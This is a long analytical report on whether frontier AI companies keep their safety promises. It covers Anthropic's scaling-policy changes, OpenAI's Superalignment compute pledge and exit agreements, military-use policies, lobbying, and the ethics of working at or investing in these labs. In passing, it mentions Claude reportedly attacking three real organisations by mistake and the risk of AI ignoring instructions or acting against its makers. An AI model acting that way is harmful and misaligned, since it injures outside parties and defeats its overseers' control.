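Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change but thinks it broke promises that people had relied on. He points to what its employees used to say. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Hubinger says he was explaining where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong,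 says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held to account.

I̶t̶ is hard to disagree.

A promise to pause matters only when a company would rather carry on. If the company can cancel the promise as soon as competition makes it hard to keep, it is closer to a forecast. Anthropic had also considered competition in 2023 and ruled it out as an excuse. It changed its policy openly, but it had probably already gained recruits and goodwill from people who thought its commitment was firmer. The organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement, a public condemnation of the company in November 2026, cited the change.

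Since then, Anthropic has acted better than its rule requires. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would admit his mistake if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The company has since paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and delayed its next big training run. Both pauses were short and voluntary.

After Anthropic adopted its safety framework, eleven other companies adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause near danger thresholds, Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

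### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. This covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and because the company was buying chips quickly, that amount would have been a shrinking share of its total.

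The team does not seem to have received even that. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never came close to receiving 20 per cent. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, as The Blaze reported. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year into the planned four. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

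OpenAI did not immediately answer when Quartz asked about the missing computing power. Altman replied to Leike in public that "he's right we have a lot more to do", but did not mention the figure. The four years had not run out, so most of the computing power might have come later. OpenAI could also have kept its promise after disbanding the team by giving the rest to other alignment researchers, but it would have to publish figures to show that it did.

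This is the clearest broken promise of the three kinds of case, because it specified an amount, a recipient and a deadline. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, but Leike's public account fits theirs. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders were lying in July 2023, since they may have meant the promise and later found that paying customers needed the chips. In that case they should have said so, as Anthropic did when it gave up its commitment to pause.

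### Bans on military use

Several AI companies once broadly prohibited military work, but Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that this has changed a lot.

| Company | Earlier position | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned "military and warfare" uses | Deleted those words in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons | Simpler rules, and some national security work fits its mission |
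| Google | Promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons | Removed the promise in February 2025 | Democracies should lead in a global competition |
| Meta | Banned military use of its Llama models | Allowed American defence agencies and contractors to use them from November 2024 | American models should stay ahead of China's |
| Anthropic | Did not allow intelligence analysis under its general rules | Made exceptions for selected government agencies in June 2024 | Governments can put the technology to good use |

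OpenAI presented its change as part of a rewrite for clarity, and few people knew of it until The Intercept, an American news site, noticed the words were gone. Google defended its change publicly, but it gave up more than the other three companies because it had made a promise about its own conduct, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. The others had changed rules for their customers, which businesses revise all the time.

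A company can work with an army and still be sincere about catastrophic risk, since someone who fears a dictator with powerful AI may honestly want democracies to have it first. But Google and Meta cited international competition to justify military work, much as Anthropic later cited competition from its rivals when it dropped its commitment to pause. If a company can drop a promise because of competition, the promise does little to restrain it in a race.

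Anthropic did keep some limits. In early 2026 it refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz concludes that a stand a company takes now offers more hope than a promise to take one later.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

The fullest collection of complaints about Anthropic's honesty is "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", a post by the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin. He published it in November 2025, three months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Samin accuses the company's leaders of telling different people different things, lobbying against strong regulation and quietly weakening their own rules. He thinks the other frontier developers are even worse, but that Anthropic's employees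 joined because they expected something better.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that somebody should collect this evidence in one place but disliked what Samin had done with it. Untrustworthy compared with what, he asked: other AI companies, companies in general, or people in general? He thought that good criticism should name a standard of behaviour and show how a company falls short of it. He also found it hard to tell what Samin knew from what he had inferred. For example, Samin wrote that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. He might have compared their staff numbers and computing budgets, or he might only have noticed that both sell products. (Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.)

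Samin answered that a blunt conclusion can still be accurate. He wanted Anthropic's employees to look at all the evidence together and ask whether they would expect it if their leaders were trustworthy. He also offered to correct any unfair passage. Ngo responded with examples of claims whose basis was unclear rather than factual errors.

Ngo's objection is a good one, but a reader can supply the missing standard, which is that a company should tell the truth about its commitments and tell people when those commitments change. Several of Samin's claims hold up well by that standard.

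The best-supported criticism is that Anthropic had some departing employees promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the practice in July 2024, after Habryka had made it public, and said that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people with safety concerns. He regretted that some had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, replied that his had explicitly barred him from doing so. The secrecy is therefore well established, and McCandlish's description of it was wrong in at least one case, though he may not have known that. Anthropic's 2026 policy prohibits agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that such a clause exists.

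Samin also says that in October 2024 Anthropic removed two promises from the Responsible Scaling Policy without telling anyone. It had promised to plan its finances for a pause and to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic's own record of changes supports him. The October 2024 entry mentions neither promise, the March 2025 entry mentions only the one about tests, and no entry mentions the one about finances. Anthropic said it was listing only the most notable changes, but in 2023 it had promised to note "any updates" in the document. On a plain reading it broke that promise, which makes this small change a clearer breach than the much larger one in 2026.

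Anthropic did record another change that Samin criticises. In May 2025, a week before it released Claude Opus 4 and had to meet its level 3 security standard, it decided that the standard would no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It explained that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing one. That may be true, but the timing is a fair reason for suspicion.

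Another complaint is that Anthropic let people believe it had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. According to Samin, two early investors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, got this impression from Anthropic. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as pushing that frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been at most a strategy, not a commitment, and no written promise has come to light. But Mowshowitz had the same impression as the investors, and he says Anthropic knew people were making major decisions because of it and did not correct them. It therefore seems fair to blame Anthropic for letting the belief spread, though not for breaking a promise.

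Other claims are weaker. Jack Clark, another co-founder, said that fines under New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, were "a real risk to smaller companies". This was misleading, because the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. Samin calls it a lie because Clark "would have known" about the threshold, one of the inferences Ngo picked out. Samin's account of private lobbying in Europe and California may be right, but it rests largely on unnamed people whose claims nobody else can check.

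### What Anthropic asks of lawmakers

Anthropic's public lobbying is easier to judge. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that testing and auditing of advanced models should be mandatory. A year later California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers write safety plans and let the state sue if the plans were inadequate. Anthropic asked lawmakers to let the state sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that the science was too young for the state to enforce particular precautions, and that its own safety policy, then less than a year old, had already proved full of ambiguities. Yet its employees were telling critics that the same policy was a firm commitment.

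California's legislature made most of the changes Anthropic wanted to the bill. The company then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. The governor vetoed the bill.

The same preference for late intervention appeared in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite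 it.

The draft is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had written eight months earlier. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most dangerous systems make a strong argument that those systems are safe, and that third parties decide whether the argument is good enough, but the draft put the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic may have thought that Congress would pass nothing stronger, but lobbyists who want a strong law usually start by asking for more than they expect to get.

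One of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause was that governments had been slow to act. A company that gives this reason has a special obligation not to slow them down further.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch or a power grab?

While some critics suspect that the companies care less about danger than they claim, others think the companies exaggerate the danger because they profit from it. One form of this second criticism is the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competition. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, used the term for the laws that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

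Samin thinks Anthropic weakens regulation, while Sacks thinks it promotes regulation to hold back its competitors. The record on SB 1047 fits Samin's complaint better. The leaked bill also does not look like an attempt to burden competitors with paperwork.

Karpf's version of the charge avoids this difficulty. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but that his worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf argues that Anthropic wants light rules that match what it already does, which would require only its competitors to change.

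Karpf's example is Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, as bank supervisors work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose enormous fines. He argues that evaluators who depend on the industry for money may be reluctant to offend it, and that those who earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares the plan to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

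This is a strong argument for giving evaluators public money and legal powers, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives. A company that sincerely thinks a precaution is necessary will probably adopt it first and then ask for a law that makes others follow, but a cynical company would do the same. To tell them apart, one would look for rules that Anthropic supports but does not yet comply with.

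The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, both sceptics of AI hype, go further than Karpf. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that people who predict doom or paradise are advertising the same product, because both groups present it as astonishingly powerful. They add that such talk distracts from harm that AI does now, for example to workers. Their argument explains vague warnings about future superintelligence quite well, but it explains less well why Anthropic would report that Claude had attacked three real organisations by mistake. Such a report may impress an investor, but it will alarm a bank that is considering whether to let Claude into its computer systems.

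### How to tell a sincere warning from a strategic one

A warning alone is weak evidence that a company is sincere, because cynical companies also have reasons to give one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If 90 per cent of sincere companies and 80 per cent of cynical ones would warn of catastrophe, a warning raises the chance that this company is sincere only from 50 to 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere companies but only 20 per cent of cynical ones would delay a profitable product because of the danger, a delay raises that chance from 50 to 75 per cent. Actions that lose a company money are therefore much better evidence than warnings. The same applies to individuals, and Coxon's warnings are more credible because he forfeited equity when he resigned.

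Private statements are also useful, since people have less reason to perform in them. Sutskever wrote memos about Altman while both were at OpenAI, and Tech Brew reports that one began with a list of alleged patterns of behaviour, starting with "Lying". This is an unproven accusation from a colleague who had turned against him. When The New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." That is a strange answer from a company whose chief executive signed a statement about extinction, though the representative may not have known about the work.

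Budgets are harder to explain away. If the leading companies published the share of their computing power they devote to safety research each year, outsiders could compare it with the companies' speeches. The Superalignment team's case shows that such a figure can be revealing, and that outsiders may need a leak to get it.

Samin suggests looking at which way a company changes its mind. He argues that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, they would sometimes become stricter and sometimes more relaxed, but they keep moving towards fewer restrictions. The test is clever, but the results are more mixed than he suggests. Since February 2026 Anthropic has required itself to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and in some cases to let outsiders review them. It has become stricter about disclosure and more relaxed about limits on what it builds. Disclosure is usually less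 of a burden than such limits, so the pattern still somewhat supports Samin's suspicion.

Sincerity is also not enough. Karnofsky appears sincere, but he still felt pressure to find that Anthropic's models were on the safe side of the line. A company that worried about its own judgement would give someone else the power to overrule it. Anthropic took a small step towards this in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These new powers do not include stopping a training run.

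## Is it wrong to work for these companies or invest in them?

A company can build a dangerous model only if people agree to work for it and investors pay for its computers. Each employee or investor can usually say that their part was small, or that someone else would have played it. Philosophers discuss such excuses under the heading of complicity, which means sharing the blame for a wrong that other people mainly commit. A person's share of the blame depends on how much they contribute, whether they share the aim, and whether the same thing would have happened without them. Complicity requires that the company is doing wrong, so anyone who thinks that Anthropic makes the world safer has no reason to feel complicit in its work.

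### How much blame does one person share?

A small share of an enormous harm can still be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company of 5,500 people raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million deaths on average, or about 14,500 for each employee. Dividing the harm equally is crude, since a leading researcher contributes far more than a receptionist, but being one of thousands of employees is still a poor excuse.

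Replaceability is a better argument. If the next candidate would have done the job 95 per cent as well, the person who takes it makes only a twentieth of that difference, or about 725 deaths. William MacAskill, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote a paper on replaceability and career choice. A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre suggests that his belief in replaceability explains why he did not see the harm done by some Wall Street jobs as a reason to avoid them.

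His own charity, 80,000 Hours, now distrusts the argument. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that a job offer is some evidence that the candidate will do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries also suggest that talent is scarce, so an extra recruit probably means more work gets done.

Hardly anyone at an AI company wants a catastrophe. The danger is a side effect, and most people judge side effects less harshly than deliberate harm. But a side effect can still be bad enough to make an act seem wrong, as in the example from a post by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) of a bombing raid that saves 101 civilians and kills 100 others. And most employees do intend to build more powerful AI, which is the source of the danger.

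80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* offers a rough test. If a job's benefits are about 100 times its harms, they probably outweigh any moral objection. The charity based that figure on its impression of what philosophers think, and allows anything from 10 to 1,000. If the benefits exceed the harms by a smaller factor, one should usually refuse a job that harms people as a means to an end, harms them without their consent, exploits them or is unjust.

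Most jobs at frontier developers would fail this test because the public has not consented. But the charity's main example is a banker who may harm some people to give money to others. Safety researchers mostly endanger and protect the same people, so the lack of consent matters less in their case.

### Capabilities, safety and policy work

80,000 Hours' overall verdict on working for frontier AI companies is "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, in security and in writing a company's safety policies. It advises people to avoid capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, and jobs in marketing, fundraising and recruitment that help a company grow, unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about its success.

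Safety work can also speed up AI progress. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers regard this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that much safety research still lowers the risk overall. Its advice, last substantially updated in August 2024, is getting out of date. 80,000 Hours considers work on a model after its main training less likely to speed up progress, but companies have since made some of their largest gains that way.

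Policy work is harder to classify because an employee may do more good than any researcher by persuading a company to support a strong law, but can also do great harm by lobbying to weaken it. 80,000 Hours thinks policy staff often do useful work but warns that they are helping their employers shape the rules that govern those companies and their competitors.

Some critics want 80,000 Hours to be stricter. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* accuses OpenAI of manipulation and recklessness, and argues that charities should not recruit for it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises the job board for not warning applicants about the companies' past behaviour. Asking for a warning seems reasonable. A complete ban would go too far, because some jobs, such as preventing criminals from stealing OpenAI's models, are useful however badly the employer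 behaves.

Mikhail Samin, whose complaints about Anthropic's honesty appear above, takes a position similar to that of 80,000 Hours. He accepts that some Anthropic employees do very useful safety research, but he wants nobody to do capabilities work there. He says dozens of people who do such work at Anthropic would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their justification depends entirely on Anthropic being much better than its rivals, so they have more reason than anyone to check whether it is. Samin has also urged Anthropic's employees to think for themselves about politics instead of deferring to Dario Amodei.

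One reader replied to Samin that the world spends vastly more on capabilities than on safety, so a company that added equal amounts to both would speed up safety by a much larger proportion. That may be true, but no frontier developer has shown that it splits its spending equally between the two.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In a long essay about the decision, he explained that he was joining even though he thinks the technology has at least a 10 per cent chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species", and that Anthropic itself might cause this or play an important part in it. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

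Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. The work suits a philosopher, and he wanted to see up close what he had been writing about. He also thinks a frontier company can do some good things that outsiders can't do as well, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He prefers a world with Anthropic to one without it, but he doesn't think his choice depends on that, since a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm.

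He concedes a good deal to his critics:

| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic may do more harm than good | He thinks it does more good, but is less sure than he would like |
| People who want to restrain AI should work outside the companies | Restraint matters, but so does learning to make AI safe, and insiders can help with both |
| Anthropic already has too many of the people who worry about safety | This is a real problem, and he is adding to it |
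| He will be less free to speak | Anthropic must approve only what he writes about his work there, and he will have a strong reason to leave if he ends up writing too little |
| Colleagues and money may bias him | He published his main views before joining, and will try to stay able to afford to leave |
| His joining will make Anthropic look more trustworthy than it is | This is partly unavoidable, so he wrote the essay to say how far his endorsement goes |

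He even has doubts about the job itself, because much of the danger may come from AI that ignores its instructions, and better instructions would do little about that. He believes the only good reason to try to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might do it first. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

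Carlsmith's position is consistent. A nurse can think a hospital is dangerous and still work there to control infections. But the nurse's work doesn't make the hospital more popular, whereas giving Claude a better character may make it both safer and more successful as a product. Carlsmith's answer about talent is the least satisfying, because every recruit can say that Anthropic has too many safety researchers but that their own case is special.

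### Did safety researchers start the race?

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, argues that people who worried about safety did great damage by working on capabilities. His main evidence comes from OpenAI before 2021. Amodei helped lead its work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic published research on how language models improve with greater size and more data and computing power. Ellen says that GPT-3 then drew the attention of researchers at rival companies.

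The researchers did this partly because they thought somebody would soon build such models anyway. Ellen replies that Google, which had invented the underlying design, held back until ChatGPT appeared, and he guesses that such a product arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI. Amodei also hoped to get ahead and use the lead to make the models safe, but OpenAI quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product.

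Another reason was what researchers call a hardware overhang. If AI research slows while chips keep getting faster, progress may later come in a sudden and more dangerous jump. Ellen objects that anyone in a race could say this, and that Altman later sought investment in making even more chips.

Ellen argues persuasively that these researchers sped up AI development by publishing results that showed competitors what to do. His estimate of a few years is much less certain, and he gives almost no credit to Anthropic's later safety research. One reader objected that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work on capabilities, the work will be left to those who care least about the danger.

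Ellen doesn't blame people who joined Anthropic later for what its founders did at OpenAI, but he asks them to consider whether they are happy to follow those leaders. Recruits may also misjudge what a company's leaders will do with their work. Amodei did so with GPT-3, even though he was much closer to OpenAI's leaders than a new employee would be.

### Investing in a company one thinks dangerous

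Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in Anthropic's first funding round despite his worries about AI. In a reply to Ellen, he said well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found it elsewhere. He spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. If AI advances quickly, his shares will be worth more when the world most needs his donations.

Tallinn admitted that the criticism is fair according to functional decision theory. Roughly, under this theory, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. An investor who follows it can't simply say that one refusal would change nothing, because many similar investors might refuse for the same reason.

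Wei Dai doubts that anyone knows how to apply the theory to human beings. He turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for more ordinary reasons. He didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in something he thought made extinction more likely, or become biased in the company's favour.

"Someone else would have done it" is a better defence for Tallinn than for a talented researcher, because one investor's money is as good as another's, but his reputation was harder to replace. He accepts that having investors known to care about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

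### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding when an organisation goes wrong. People can leave, which he called "exit", or try to change things by complaining, which he called "voice". Managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave. But those who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its most determined critics.

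Resigning deprives an AI company of a skilled worker and can attract attention, as Jacob Coxon's resignation did, but it also ends that person's access. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives examples of people leaving OpenAI and people staying. Daniel Kokotajlo left and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Employees who stayed raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. 80,000 Hours warns that such influence "may disappear soon", presumably because companies will need researchers less as AI does more of the research.

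Employees have often criticized their own companies. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, The Hill reported. In 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

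### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might move too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet.

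akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatories. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The last column below comes from a count later on the first day, which Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes. It uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, and its figure for Google assumes about 10,000 staff, far fewer than the whole company employs.

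| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No figure |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No figure |

Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed the letter by the end of the first day, though some may not have heard of it.

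Of the 1,134 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", 267 (24 per cent) were anonymous. Six of the 13 signatories of the 2024 letter also withheld their names, but they were criticising their employers. "Pacing the Frontier" criticised no company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Some signatories may just have wanted to avoid strangers online. Still, if almost a quarter withheld their names from a letter this mild, more pointed criticism probably goes unspoken.

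The signatories also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thinks the pace is not yet dangerous. Swante Scholz of Google worries that his own company is making a catastrophe more likely. Scholz's comment is voice in Hirschman's sense, but few of the others criticise an employer so directly.

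Nate Soares thought the letter far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is greater than the wording suggests, but thinks a demand to stop would have deterred many signatories. He is probably right, since the letter was valuable mainly because so many rivals signed it.

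Amodei also signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. A letter from employees is no longer a complaint to management once a chief executive signs it. It can also look absurd for Amodei to ask the government to help slow down work that he directs.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests a more charitable reading, that the companies are in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which none will stop alone even if all would prefer to stop together. A chief executive in that position can sincerely want a rule for everyone. Competition law makes the dilemma harder to escape because it may forbid rivals from agreeing among themselves to slow down.

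But chief executives can do much more than sign letters, such as delaying their own models, letting inspectors in and proposing terms to their rivals. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter and said he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Amodei has since proposed a law and delayed a training run, so he has backed his signature with action. By signing, he also publicly accepted that the world may need more time, which gives his employees a standard to hold him to.

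### Can ten people make a difference?

Some people stay at these companies because they think a few insiders could make a big difference. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company in a hurry where only ten employees take seriously the risk that AI will act against its makers' wishes. The ten could collect evidence of danger, add safeguards and do research. But their safeguards would have to be cheap, need little computing power and cause colleagues almost no trouble, or the company would undo them.

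Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google, replied that almost nothing useful meets the last condition. Shlegeris had suggested such a group might get 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Shah thought 0.3 per cent was more likely for ten people among a thousand researchers, but agreed they could do useful work with it.

Insiders may also know less than outsiders think. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that companies keep some secrets from their own staff, and that employees wait for news of other companies like everyone else.

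Shlegeris says his argument does not apply to Anthropic, which already has many people who would try to adopt sensible precautions. If he is right, the next safety researcher might do more good at a company with very few such people, though that company would probably also be the least willing to listen.

### Pay and equity

Employees who decide that staying is best for the world may be right, but they also usually earn more by staying. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon have tens of millions of dollars, or even billions. Companies often hand over shares in stages, so employees nearly always have another payment to wait for. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

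Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader deciding whether to work at Anthropic ought to know this, though it doesn't make 80,000 Hours' career advice wrong.

80,000 Hours advises employees to keep enough savings to quit and to have friends whose incomes do not depend on the company. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 went further and wrote down in advance reasons to resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised not to count pay or planned donations as reasons to stay.

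After Anthropic rewrote that policy in 2026, a critic asked what could still count as a violation. A resignation rule based on a company's policy gets weaker whenever the company weakens the policy. Employees would do better to choose a condition their employer can't rewrite, such as the release of a model that outside testers have judged too dangerous.

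## How do journalists and watchdogs hold the companies to account?

People who resign from an AI company can warn the public only if they are free to speak, and until May 2024 many of OpenAI's former employees were not. The public learned this because a journalist obtained the contracts. Disclosing what a company has hidden is one of two main methods that journalists and watchdogs (groups that monitor companies) use to hold AI developers to account. The other is scoring what the companies publish, so that readers can compare them. Disclosure can uncover a problem that nobody had thought to ask about, but it usually needs a source inside the company. Scoring puts the same questions to every company, but it works badly when a company publishes little. (Journalists also draw attention to changes that a company makes openly, as TIME did when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.)

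### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". Other former employees were just as quiet. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the American news site Vox, explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). Piper reported that OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that prohibited them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or mentioning that the agreement existed.

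Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares in the company they had earned by working there long enough. Equity often made up most of an OpenAI employee's pay and could be worth millions of dollars. Many companies offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual". Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, confirmed that he had left without signing and given up what would probably have been a huge sum.

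After the article appeared, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether they were right, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman apologised. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

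Piper's second article, on 22 May, made this harder to believe. Former employees had given her hundreds of pages of documents, several signed by OpenAI's leaders.

| Document | Terms | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Staff had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
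| Non-disparagement agreement | In return for silence, staff received only the equity they had already earned | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, April 2023 | OpenAI could cancel the equity of people who did not sign or whom it dismissed, and could choose who was allowed to sell | Altman |

The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured people. In two cases it gave them seven days to sign long, complicated papers. When one former employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

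Another former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers, the occasional sales at which a private company's staff can sell their shares. Without these sales, the shares may be worth nothing for years. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity, even though it had threatened to leave this man with shares he could not sell.

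Altman's signature on the documents does not prove that he knew about the threats, because chief executives sign many long legal papers and may not read every clause. Gizmodo went a little too far in concluding that the documents suggested he did know. But if he did not read the clauses, he gave his company power over his employees' savings without checking what he was signing. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, so by his account people at OpenAI knew about it for weeks before Piper's first article.

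On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released most former staff from the clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception where the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. In the memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

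Piper called the release a huge step forward, but pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let critics take part in future share sales. It was hard to tell whom OpenAI had released. Few people had confirmed their release publicly, and because the agreement itself was secret, former employees who stayed silent might still be bound by it or might just have no criticism to make. The online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free to speak should announce it, so that outsiders could pay more attention to those who stayed silent.

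### Anthropic changes its own agreements

Anthropic's secret non-disparagement agreements were less coercive than OpenAI's because, according to Anthropic co-founder McCandlish, the company had never tied them to vested equity. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda describes signing one in 2022, after six months at the company, in return for a cash payment. He had no equity to lose and could have refused, and he now thinks he undervalued his freedom to speak.

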